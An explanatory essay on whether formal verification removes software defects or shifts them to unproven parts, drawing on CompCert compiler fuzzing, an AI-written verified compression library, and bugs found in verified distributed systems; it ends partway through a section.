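# Does formal verification reduce software defects or only move them?

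## What a software proof covers and what it takes on trust

Formal verification means proving, with a machine checking every step, that a program satisfies a written mathematical statement of what it must do. Programmers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and the protocols that keep groups of servers in agreement. For decades, the labor involved kept it rare. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at about twenty person-years, compared with two to build the kernel. Language models now write such proofs too, and the effort required is falling.

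Engineers disagree about whether proving one component of a system correct leaves the whole system with fewer bugs or with about as many in other places. Some consider the proof a clear gain because it eliminates whole kinds of mistakes from the code it covers. Others reply that every proof has limits, and they expect failures to concentrate just beyond them. Judging between these views requires knowing what a proof establishes.

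### A theorem with an "if" in front

A verification theorem guarantees that a program behaves as specified, provided that the specification, the assumptions about the program's surroundings and the tools are all correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) say that every guarantee of machine-checked verification depends on this condition.

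A software proof covers only the inputs that meet its theorem's conditions. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) discusses a function, written in the programming language Rust, that replaces a number x by its remainder on division by 3,329. To avoid a slow division, the function multiplies x by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 bits of the product to get a quotient, and subtracts 3,329 times that quotient from x. For x = 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671, the correct remainder. According to the theorem, if x is below 6,658, the function finishes without an error and returns exactly the remainder. The theorem does not cover larger inputs, such as twenty trillion, which makes the multiplication overflow.

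Besides the condition on x written in the theorem, the result depends on several unstated conditions. The translation tool must have converted the Rust faithfully into the prover's language, the compiler must have turned the same Rust into matching machine code, and the processor must execute that code as its manual describes.

CompCert, a verified C compiler, comes with a theorem of the same form. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) state it in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. If the compiler succeeds on a program, and the program executes with no undefined behaviour, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Undefined behaviour is an operation for which the C standard sets no result, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem guarantees nothing about the assembly code for a program that does this.

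A software proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes a decompressor for the Zstandard file format. The format's standard gives three sample outputs for one table-building routine, and a unit test can compare the routine's output with those three. The post's theorem covers every table that the routine returns. It establishes that each table has the right size, that each symbol gets the right number of entries, and that every step leads to a valid entry.

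### A compressor and its inverse

Take a program C that compresses files and a program D that decompresses them. The obvious thing to prove is that D undoes C:

for every file x, D(C(x)) = x.

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives a theorem of this kind for lean-zip, an AI-written version of a common compression library, for inputs under a gigabyte. The statement is short, and strong. It follows, for example, that two different files never compress to the same output: if C(x) = C(y), then x = D(C(x)) = D(C(y)) = y. No amount of testing would establish that.

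The equation D(C(x)) = x, where C compresses a file and D decompresses it, leaves out many requirements, including that C make files smaller. If C and D both return their input unchanged, the equation holds but no file shrinks. A specification that requires compression must also include a statement about length. The obvious one, that the output is always shorter, is false for every lossless compressor, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones.

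The theorem also doesn't cover malformed files, because the equation only describes what D does with outputs of C. A damaged download, or a file that an attacker built by hand, may not be an output of C, and the theorem would still hold if D crashed on it or returned rubbish. The equation also doesn't require C and D to follow the published file format. If both implement the same misreading of the standard, the equation could still hold even though D can't open files made by other software.

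The equation also sets no limit on resources. It treats D as a mathematical function, which cannot run out of memory, so a D that needs a terabyte of memory to decompress a photograph still satisfies it. The equation also omits the runtime, the support code that allocates memory and reads files while the program runs.

People writing proofs can close many of these gaps with further theorems, such as one showing that D returns either a result or a clean error message on every input, but they have to think of those theorems first. Lim and colleagues constructed a small library to show how easily one can be overlooked. Its three functions open a stream of data, read a chunk from it, and close it. They consider a valid proof that a client program that opens a stream, reads once and closes it will never crash, for any input up to 64 megabytes. However, the read function limits each request to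 the total length of the stream, when it should limit it to the part that remains. A client that twice asks for 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream therefore runs 16 bytes past the end on the second request. The proof misses this bug because it covers only a single read, when the total and remaining lengths are equal.

### From requirement to running machine

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the running system. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not the part is trustworthy. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the term comes from the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, where it included the mechanism that controls access to the system. In verification, the term has come to include only the parts that no machine-checked proof covers.

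The top layer is the requirement, which is what people want from the software. It may be only in their heads or written down in ordinary language. A requirement can be mistaken, as when a hospital asks for the wrong dosage rule. A proof cannot cover this layer because only mathematical statements can be proved.

The specification is that mathematical statement. Fonseca and colleagues divide it into the properties the system must have and the assumptions about its environment, such as the network and the file system. It can contain a transcription error, a false assumption or an omission. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, writes on its page *The Proof* that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which builds on seL4, lists the same limitation as inherent in all verification against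 a specification. Engineers have ways to catch such errors, but none proves that the specification matches the intention. Ho and colleagues transcribe cryptographic standards line by line so that a reviewer can compare the two texts. They also run the specification on official test data and prove extra facts about it, for example that decryption reverses encryption.

Gaps in a proof can be deliberate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, prove that if a user of a small teaching operating system types a command to print "hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. They add that the theorem does not require any output to appear. The theorem is a safety property, a statement that nothing bad happens, so a system that never outputs anything would satisfy it. A statement that something good eventually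 happens is a liveness property, which must be proved separately.

The proven code comes below the specification. If everything it relies on is right, it can have only the defects that the specification permits, such as running slowly or leaking a secret key through the time a calculation takes. Ho and colleagues do not cover these timing leaks in their proofs and leave them to testing of the compiled program.

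Proven code usually reaches the network, the disk or the operating system through a shim, a thin layer of unproven code. A shim's typical bug is to break an assumption that the proof relies on. For instance, a network read may return only half a message. If the shim passes that half on as a complete message, the proven component receives input that its specification ruled out, and its theorem no longer applies. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. The software has wrappers of this kind around its random-number source and its network connections. The prover checks that the calling code respects each wrapper's contract, but does not analyse the wrapper's body.

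The verification boundary separates code with machine-checked proofs from code that people trust without them. It often falls within a single product. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* explains that part of the company's cryptographic library still lacks proofs, and that each package's documentation lists the modules and properties that have them.

The remaining software layers include the toolchain: the provers, translators, compilers and build scripts that check a proof and turn proven source into a running program. Its central part is the proof checker, usually a small program called a kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel). A fault that lets a checker accept something false is a soundness bug. The Ethereum Foundation points out a less obvious risk in the prover Lean. Before the kernel checks a theorem, another component translates it from the notation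 people write into the kernel's own language. A bug in that component could lead the kernel to certify a valid proof of a different statement from the one written, though it would not let anyone prove a falsehood.

Some toolchains also convert proven source into an ordinary programming language, and errors can arise where the two meet. Monniaux and Boulmé give a small example in the prover Coq, since renamed Rocq. The programmer declares, as an axiom, that an outside function always returns at least 3, then links it to code that returns 0. Coq accepts a proof that a test for "at least 1" always succeeds, but the test fails when the program runs. Monniaux and Boulmé note that CompCert's source contains no axiom of this kind about an outside function's behaviour.

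A proof about source code also relies on the compiler, which optimises the program and translates it into machine instructions. A wrong-code bug is a compiler defect that produces a program behaving differently from its source, so even a flawless source-level proof may not hold for the compiled program. *The Prover Is the Judge* lists such bugs among the remaining risks because an unverified compiler built the software. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid the problem by proving their theorem about the compiled file itself, which takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base. They must instead trust a detailed mathematical model of the processor, its memory and its devices.

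The finished program depends on a runtime and an operating system. A memory allocator may return a smaller block than the program requested, or a system call may not behave as documented. The program also depends on a processor, which may not behave as its manual describes. Proof can address part of this risk. *Granite* (2026) removes a processor design from the trusted computing base, but still relies on about 700 lines that describe what the processor's instructions should do and reveal, a model of memory, the proof checker, and the program that prints the circuit in a hardware language. The physical chip must still be trusted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* mentions that a cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory, and no theorem about the kernel protects against that.

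### Proofs about programs and proofs about designs

The word "verified" also covers proofs that involve no running program. An engineer can describe a protocol in a modelling language, as a set of states and permitted steps, and prove properties of that description. De Moura reports that the verification tool Veil has proved agreement and validity, for any number of machines, for Rabia, a protocol servers use to reach a common decision. Such a proof concerns the design, so a programmer who implements the design in C can still forget to check the length of a message.

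Checking a model does not always prove that it is correct in all cases. Donaldson (2026) describes using Alloy, a modelling tool, to examine every instance of a model up to a chosen size. This approach relies on the assumption that most faults show up in small instances. It is more systematic than ordinary testing, but it can miss larger counterexamples. Someone weighing a claim of verification therefore needs to know whether it concerns a model, source code or a compiled file, and whether it covers all cases or only those up to some limit.

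### Defects, failures and how testers find them

A defect, or bug, is a fault in code, specification or tool that can make the system do something other than what is wanted. A failure is an occasion when a defect makes the running system do so. The faulty read function above is a defect from the day someone writes it, but it causes no failure until a client reads twice. Verification removes defects, but the failures users experience need not decrease in proportion.

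Defect density is the number of known defects divided by the size of the software, usually in thousands of lines of code. Six known defects in 20,000 lines give a density of 0.3. Because only known defects count, a program that nobody has examined has a density of zero. Two other terms help describe whether verification moves defects. A residual defect is one still present after verification. An added defect exists only because somebody did the verification, such as a fault in a proof script or in the prover.

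Many of the known defects in compilers and other large programs were found by fuzzing, which means testing with very many automatically generated inputs. Crashes are easy to notice, but wrong answers are harder to detect because the tester needs some way of knowing the right one. Donaldson discusses this difficulty, which is known as the oracle problem. One way around it is differential testing, which runs the same input through several implementations and treats disagreement as a sign of a bug. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, tests compilers this way. The method also works on proof checkers, and Lean (2026) hosts a public arena where comparing independently written kernels can reveal mistakes in them. Differential testing misses any mistake that all the implementations share, because their outputs still agree.

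A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of hazardous technology write safety cases for regulators or their own management, usually drawing on a mix of tests, measurements and expert judgement. If part of the argument rests on a formal proof, that part also depends on the theorem's assumptions.

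## The case that verification removes defects

Engineers who consider verification a clear gain point out that testing only samples a program's possible inputs. If a theorem rules out some kind of bug, the proven code contains no instance of it, however rare the input that would trigger it. The 2026 blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* says, "Verification works where it is applied." These engineers add that the bug need not reappear elsewhere. When a programmer corrects a mistake in a compiler's optimiser, the parser still has exactly the bugs it had before.

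### How a proof exposes a bad optimisation

Much of the evidence for this view comes from compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, explain that many optimisations analyse a piece of the program, check that a certain change would be safe, and then make the change. The most common root cause among the bugs they examined was a faulty safety check.

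One example comes from LLVM, the compiler framework behind the C compiler Clang. LLVM can shorten the condition "x = a or x < b", where a and b are constants, to "x < b" if a is less than b, because an x equal to a is then already less than b. One version of LLVM did this to "x = 0 or x < −3", although 0 is not less than −3. Its safety check compared the constants as unsigned 32-bit numbers, which turned −3 into 4,294,967,293, so the check passed. As a result, the shortened condition is false when x = 0, although the original is true.

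A test reveals this bug only if it contains a condition of this shape, with suitable constants, and runs it with x = 0. To verify the optimisation, a programmer would have to prove this statement:

whenever the check accepts a and b, then for every x, (x = a or x < b) is true exactly when x < b is true.

The statement is false with the unsigned check, since a = 0, b = −3 and x = 0 is a counterexample. The programmer can complete the proof only after repairing the check, unless the proof checker has a soundness bug. The finished proof covers all 2⁹⁶ combinations of three 32-bit numbers.

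Ordinary test suites can miss such bugs even in code that they execute, because a line of code can give the right result on one input and the wrong result on another. The test suite of GCC, the GNU project's compiler, ran about 75.1% of the lines in GCC's source. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs, the figure rose only to 75.6%, yet random programs like these exposed dozens of GCC bugs. *Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (Zhang, Sun and Su, 2016) describes a GCC bug that had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. The test program gives one variable two names, stores 1 under the first name and 2 under the second, and then returns the variable. It should return 2, but it returned 1 because GCC treated the names as separate variables.

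Proving software correct requires a written specification. Yang and colleagues point out that most compiler developers never state precisely what their optimisations must preserve, which leaves a verification tool with nothing to check. CompCert's developers did write such a specification, so its optimiser can be used to test whether proof prevents optimisation bugs.

### Random C programs against eleven compilers

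Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for compiler bugs by differential testing, with programs from their random generator, Csmith.

When compilers disagree about a program's result, this reveals a compiler bug only if the program has a single correct meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several results, for example by evaluating a function's arguments in any order. Two correct compilers can produce different answers from a program that depends on either. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exist to avoid generating such programs.

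Csmith first creates random data types, then builds the program from the top down, starting with one function. At each point it picks a construct, such as a loop or an assignment, at random, using a table of probabilities. A filter rejects choices that the language forbids at that point, such as a `continue` statement outside a loop. Csmith also tracks which variables each pointer may refer to and which variables each expression may read or change. If a new fragment might use a pointer to a variable that no longer exists, Csmith discards it and tries again.

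Some hazards depend on values known only when the program runs. For these, Csmith adds guards to the program, including wrapper functions around arithmetic that might overflow and remainder operations that keep array indexes in range. The generated program prints a checksum of the final values of its non-pointer global variables.

If two compilers, or two optimisation settings of one compiler, produce different checksums for the same program, at least one of the translations is wrong. With three or more compilers, a majority vote suggests which. The vote would fail if most compilers made the same mistake, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong checksum. About a tenth of the generated programs apparently never finish, so the testers set a time limit.

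They reported bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Five were open source, five were commercial, and the eleventh was CompCert. Every one of them crashed on valid programs and also silently produced wrong code. In each commercial compiler, a few hours of testing were enough to find both kinds of error. The total came to more than 325 previously unknown bugs, of which 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers classed 25 of theirs as serious enough to hold up a release. For GCC and LLVM, Yang and colleagues sorted the bugs by the part of the compiler that contained them:

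| Part of the compiler | GCC | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end (reads the source) | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end (optimises an internal form) | 49 | 75 |
| Back end (emits machine instructions) | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

The middle end accounts for 49 of the 66 classified bugs in GCC and 75 of the 159 in LLVM. These proportions partly reflect the design of the test. Yang and colleagues tuned Csmith to exercise optimisers and did not try to cover the unusual C syntax that might make a front end fail, so the table is poor evidence that front ends are nearly free of bugs. It does show that the optimisers of two heavily used compilers contained many bugs that years of ordinary testing had missed.

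### CompCert under the same test

The first silent wrong-code bug that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert came from this function:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

In C, the expression `1 && x` is 1 if x is non-zero and 0 otherwise. Since −1 is smaller than both values, the function should always return 1, but CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC generated code that returned 0. The comparison should be signed, because the result of `1 && x` is a signed integer even though x is unsigned. In an unsigned comparison, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295, which is larger than 1, so the result is 0.

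This bug and five similar ones were in CompCert's front end, which then included unproven code. Errors there could change a program's meaning before it reached the proven passes, so theorems about those passes did not cover them. Partly in response to the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proven part of the compiler to include C's integer promotions and other implicit conversions, the rules at issue in `bar`. People who see verification as a gain think it should work this way, with testing showing where the proofs stop and developers then extending them.

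Two further bugs exposed a gap in the specification. When a function starts, it reserves a block of memory, called a stack frame, for its local variables. CompCert sometimes did this with an instruction such as:

```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

The number in this PowerPC instruction has to fit into 16 bits, so it can't be lower than −32,768. CompCert's proof allowed −44,432 because its mathematical model of the processor set no limit on the number. The model's designers had assumed that the assembler, which turns written instructions into bytes, would reject out-of-range values. It did, so the user got an error instead of a faulty program.

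Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes in CompCert. A crash on a valid program is a defect, but it doesn't contradict CompCert's theorem, which, as Monniaux and Boulmé state it, applies only when compilation succeeds.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports tests of C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert, a formally verified compiler, was the only one tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six CPU-years of testing. Csmith found middle-end bugs in every other compiler tested but none in CompCert. The paper concludes that developing optimisations inside a proof framework "has tangible benefits for compiler users".

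Developers can also reach a clean result without proof, by repeatedly testing and fixing. According to *We have a Csmith-proof framework* (2011), the developers of Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, fixed roughly 50 bugs in six months of testing with Csmith. Afterwards, every component they could test this way seemed immune, apart from a couple of minor limitations. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with a million random programs, LLVM's wrong-code error rate also fell, from about 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002% in version 2.8, although it climbed to 7.5% in between.

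Repeated fixing could explain why CompCert's front end became clean, since its developer acted on six reports there, but it is a poor explanation for the optimiser. Yang and colleagues report no middle-end wrong-code bugs in CompCert that needed fixing, whereas Frama-C's developers had to remove about 50 bugs before Csmith stopped finding them. A better rival explanation is that CompCert optimises less aggressively than GCC or LLVM at their higher settings, which leaves fewer places to make a mistake. The experiment can't separate the effect of proof from that of a simpler design.

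Csmith also covered only part of the C language. In 2011 its programs contained no strings, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation. It would have missed any wrong-code bug that needed one of these features or that appeared only when separately compiled files were linked. Six CPU-years without an error are therefore evidence that CompCert rarely miscompiles the kind of program Csmith generates, but much weaker evidence about the rest of C.

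Yang and colleagues regarded proof and testing as complementary, because verification usually covers only a small part of a stack of tools, while a test exercises the whole stack. Tests of that kind exposed the bugs in the front end and the processor model.

### Later fuzzing of CompCert

After 2011, CompCert gained a better register allocator, 64-bit integers and function inlining, an optimisation that replaces a call with a copy of the function's body. One of Csmith's creators later tested these additions. He compiled a million random programs using version 2.0 without inlining, and another million using version 2.1 with heavy inlining. He found no miscompilation by CompCert in either run.

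Two unverified compilers, GCC and Clang, did almost as well as CompCert in these tests when their optimisations were switched off. GCC miscompiled one program in the first run, and neither made a detectable mistake in the second. CompCert still produced better code than they did at that setting. The tester expected GCC and Clang to miscompile a few programs in every million with their optimisations on.

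Csmith did find other faults in the new versions. CompCert's main developer said that 64-bit integers had added many new cases throughout the compiler, and that Csmith exposed several that were missing, which made the back end stop with an internal error. Proofs cover much of that back end, but the theorem still holds if the compiler stops, so a valid program may fail to compile.

Zhang and colleagues tested CompCert with a different method. They took small existing test programs, removed the variable names, and filled the gaps with every combination of variables, except those that produced equivalent programs. Swapping two names throughout a program doesn't change what it does, so they generated only one program from each group that differed only in this way. For the ten-year-old GCC bug described above, this cut the number of candidate programs from 3,125 to 52.

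In about three weeks, Zhang and colleagues found 29 bugs that made CompCert crash. The developers confirmed all of them and had fixed 25 by November 2016. Zhang and colleagues did not break the bugs down by component, so it is unclear how many were in proven code. They reported no wrong-code bugs in CompCert, but only 8 of the 217 bugs they reported in GCC and Clang were wrong-code bugs. At that rate, 29 reports would include about one, so finding none in CompCert is weak evidence.

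A newer fuzzer can find many bugs that a long-used one misses. In *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (2020), Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr tested GCC, LLVM and Intel's C++ compiler after Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM. Their generator, YARPGen, varies the style of its programs to trigger particular optimisations. One stretch of code may consist almost entirely of bitwise operations, and another may reuse the same constants many times. Over two years they found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler. Of the GCC bugs, 50 were in the middle end and 51 caused wrong code. They explain that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler, which may still be faulty.

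In *GrayC* (2023), Even-Mendoza, Sharma and colleagues reported a similar result. They ran Csmith continuously for six months on GCC 11 and Clang 13 and found no bugs. Their own fuzzer, also called GrayC, changes existing programs and keeps the variants that reach new parts of the compiler's code. It found 30 confirmed bugs in GCC, LLVM, Microsoft's compiler and Frama-C, all of them crashes or hangs. Twelve were in Frama-C, which had seemed immune to Csmith in 2011, although some may have been in code written since then.

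Neither team tested CompCert, so the fuzzing evidence for its optimiser rests mainly on Csmith, a tool that later failed to find bugs in compilers that still had them. Monniaux and Boulmé also acknowledge bugs in CompCert that could have made it produce incorrect code without warning. Even so, the contrast with unproven optimisers has lasted. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr's *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* describes a rebuilt YARPGen that found another 122 bugs in GCC, Clang and several compilers for parallel hardware, even after more than a decade of fuzzing.

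### A compression library written and proved by AI agents

Specialists built CompCert over many years. AI agents can now write large programs in far less time, but without proofs those programs may be unreliable. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, discusses a C compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude. In tests posted online, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

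Ten AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip in Lean, which is both a programming language and a prover, and also proved that decompression reverses compression. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend spent testing the library in April 2026.

He removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of the library, along with its links to an existing C compression library, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. He didn't tell the agent that the code was verified, in case it gave up early. The agent launched 16 fuzzers against six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, gzip decompression and compression. It also wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on known attacks against older compression software. Tools such as AddressSanitizer and Valgrind checked for memory errors that might not cause an immediate crash.

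In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the software 105,823,818 times. They found four inputs that crashed it but no memory errors in the library's own code. The crashes revealed two bugs. One was in Lean's C++ runtime, which every Lean program uses. The other was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the structure of a ZIP file and had no theorems proved about it.

Both bugs start with the compressed size that a ZIP file records for each file inside it. An attacker can set this number to any value, but the archive parser called the runtime to read that many bytes without first comparing the number with the actual size of the ZIP file.

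Suppose the attacker claims a size of several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. The runtime tries to reserve that much memory, fails, and stops the whole program with an out-of-memory error. A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to cause this. In a service that unpacks files for many users, one such upload could cut off everyone, so security engineers call this kind of bug a denial of service. The standard unzip program avoids it by checking the claimed size first.

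Now suppose the attacker claims the largest size that 64 bits can hold, 2⁶⁴ − 1. Before reading n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because each array needs a 24-byte header. The sum is

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23.

This number doesn't fit into 64 bits, so the processor drops the 2⁶⁴ and keeps 23. The runtime reserves about 23 bytes, less than the header alone requires. It then calls the operating system's file-reading function with a limit of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The function copies in the file's contents and overwrites memory that belongs to other parts of the program. This is a heap buffer overflow, a bug that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

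The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 released by then. A five-line Lean program could trigger it without using lean-zip. A size check in lean-zip's archive parser would have blocked this route to the overflow, but other Lean programs would have stayed exposed until someone fixed the runtime. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

The locations of these bugs fit the view that verification removes defects. The fuzzers found no bugs in the compression and decompression code, which the proofs covered. The bugs were in the archive parser, which had no proofs, and in the runtime, which was part of the trusted computing base. The post draws a parallel with CompCert's unproven front end.

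The proofs may not explain the absence of memory errors, because Lean's type system and safe array handling prevent most such errors in any program, whether or not it has been verified. The agent credited Lean's type system and its rules for recursion with eliminating entire classes of bugs. To isolate the effect of the proofs, a tester would need to fuzz a similar Lean library that has no proofs.

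The fuzzers also tested for different faults from those that lean-zip's main theorem rules out. They could detect crashes, memory errors and undefined behaviour, but the post describes no check that decompressed files had the right contents. The theorem rules out wrong contents only for files under a gigabyte that lean-zip itself compressed. For files made by other software, a tester could compare lean-zip's output with that of an established decompressor.

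## The case that verification moves defects to the unproven parts

The two bugs in lean-zip, one in an unproven parser and the other in Lean's runtime, also fit a less favourable view, that years of work on a proof may change little for users if most failures come from the parts it leaves out. A crash takes a service down whether the faulty code was proven or not.

This view contains three claims. The first is that the failures that remain after verification are mostly just outside the verified part of a system. The second is that verification adds defects, because specifications and proof tools are complicated and can be wrong. The third is that developers and users examine a program less carefully once it is labeled "verified". The critics discussed below argue for different parts of this view, and they do not claim that verification merely relocates bugs.

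### The 1979 critique

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, attacked program verification when, they said, nobody had yet verified a working system. Their main argument was about how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. Mathematicians catch such errors by reading a proof, restating it and using it in their own work. De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody would do this with a proof about a program, because such proofs are "long and involved but shallow", and concluded that they could not raise anyone's confidence.

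Today a proof checker examines every step, so belief in the theorem no longer depends on people reading the proof carefully. Checkers have accepted proofs of CompCert and seL4, although De Millo and colleagues had also predicted that an automatic verifier would never accept a real-life program.

De Millo and colleagues' other arguments have lasted better. They argued that no proof covers the informal step from a requirement to a specification, and that agreement between a program and its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. A programmer whose proof fails may change the specification until the program satisfies it, and the finished proof may then preserve the original misunderstanding. They also cited an estimate that more than half the code in any real production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which they considered impossible to verify.

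The claim about the "verified" label comes from the same article. De Millo and colleagues feared what they called the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe a system cannot fail strip out its safeguards, so that any failure is "massive and uncontrolled". Their example was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Several leading supporters of verification had written that Euclid made no special provision for handling exceptions because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. Without such provision, a program has no orderly way to respond when, say, a disk read fails.

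Donaldson, who has worked on both formal methods and fuzzing, says the 1979 article was right that re-proving code after a change would be laborious. When seL4's developers added one feature to the kernel, re-verification took about a person-year. If a team changes proven code without repairing the proof, that code is no longer proven.

### Replies from defenders of verification

*Communications of the ACM* published the article and later printed eleven letters about it. Pomerantz and Glazer (1979) sent congratulations in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Maurer, who had taught verification for eight years, sent a long rebuttal.

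Maurer defended verification but agreed that no proof can show that a specification is what the users wanted. In Maurer's experience, specifications usually contained more bugs than programs did. Maurer expected the bugs left in a verified program to be specification errors, such as a failure to forbid cheques for $0.00. Maurer did not see this as a reason to give up proofs, but thought a verifier should print every assumption of the proof along with the word "verified", to make the label harder to misread.

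Turner, another correspondent, argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, about as long as the one it describes and just as prone to error. A verifier would only show that two encodings of the same task agree. De Millo and colleagues replied that if specifications were less error-prone than programs, there would be no point in writing the program.

The answer to both is that a specification can leave out how to compute the result, so some specifications are very short, such as the one-line equation for a compressor and its inverse. Others are long. Donaldson reports that CompCert's compiler takes about 6,000 lines of Coq, and the definitions of its source, intermediate and target languages take about 4,000. Turner's estimate is roughly right for these definitions, but a CompCert user has to trust only those for C and assembly, because the intermediate languages do not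 appear in the final theorem.

Lamport compared an unproven program to a mathematical conjecture. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he credits the article by De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but says it contrasted a reasonable engineering approach without verification with an unrealistic version of verification. He writes that only the most naive supporters of verification believed in that version, though there were quite a few of them. De Millo and colleagues replied to the letters that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. In 1979, neither side had experiments like Csmith's to cite.

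### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) raised a more basic objection in *Program Verification*. He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction can establish facts about it, whereas a program is a causal model of that structure. A program runs on a physical machine, and only experience can show how such a machine behaves. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

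In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying the field had never promised an absolute guarantee about execution on hardware. They also said he had overlooked work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. In a response printed with their letter, Fetzer said that Hoare and Dijkstra, two pioneers of the field, had made such promises. He denied calling verification useless, but maintained that it cannot guarantee how a program performs and that nobody should pursue it believing it can.

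Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refutes the blanket claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is so weak that it is always true, a one-step proof shows that any program satisfies it. This doesn't refute the narrower claim about the machine's behaviour, because such a specification guarantees nothing about that behaviour.

*Deductive program verification (a practitioner's commentary)*, published in *Minds and Machines* in 1992, argues that proving an algorithm correct cannot establish that a program based on it is trustworthy, because the proof relies on assumptions that real computers violate. The blogger egdaylight maintains that verification can at best apply to mathematical models of a system.

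Defenders can accept this and still value proofs. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that proofs about a security architecture typically assume unbreakable encryption. In Paulson's view, engineers must address every such assumption somehow, though not necessarily with another proof. Fetzer's argument implies that some assumptions will always lie outside the proof, but it gives no estimate of how many bugs they hide, which would require inspecting real systems.

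### Sixteen bugs in three proven systems

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs about their implementations as well as their designs.

IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. The servers agree on the order of clients' requests through a protocol, MultiPaxos in IronFleet and Raft in Verdi. Chapar stores values under names and offers a weaker guarantee called causal consistency. If one client posts a question and another posts an answer after reading it, anyone who sees the answer should also be able to see the question.

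The team read the source code and documentation, looking for assumptions that might be false. They wrote test cases and built a fuzzer that imitated awkward but permitted behaviour by the network and file system. It duplicated and reordered packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

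They found 16 bugs:

| System | Shim | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 3 |

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the protocols and found none. Of the 11 shim bugs, five involved network communication, three involved disk operations and three involved limits on memory or message size. Nine could make a server crash or hang. The faulty layers were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base.

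These results support the claim that remaining failures concentrate at the verification boundary. They don't show that shims are worse than the rest of the trusted computing base, because the team did not look for bugs in operating systems, hardware or the core of the provers. Comparing the systems is more informative. IronFleet had the fewest unproven components and no shim bugs. Its developers had proved that every message fits into a network packet, while oversized messages caused two of Verdi's bugs.

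Another Verdi bug is harder to assign to either the proven or the unproven part. Verdi's developers used Coq to translate proven source into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. One of the resulting functions lists the requests that a lagging server has missed and calls itself once for each request. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory reserved for them and crashed the leader. The recovering server could then crash the others in turn. The proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim bug because it involves a limit of the runtime, but the crashing function came from proven source.

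### A request that became two

Several of Verdi's bugs came from simple mistakes in the shim. For example, the shim crashed when a network read returned only part of a request. A more serious bug let a client insert an extra command into a request.

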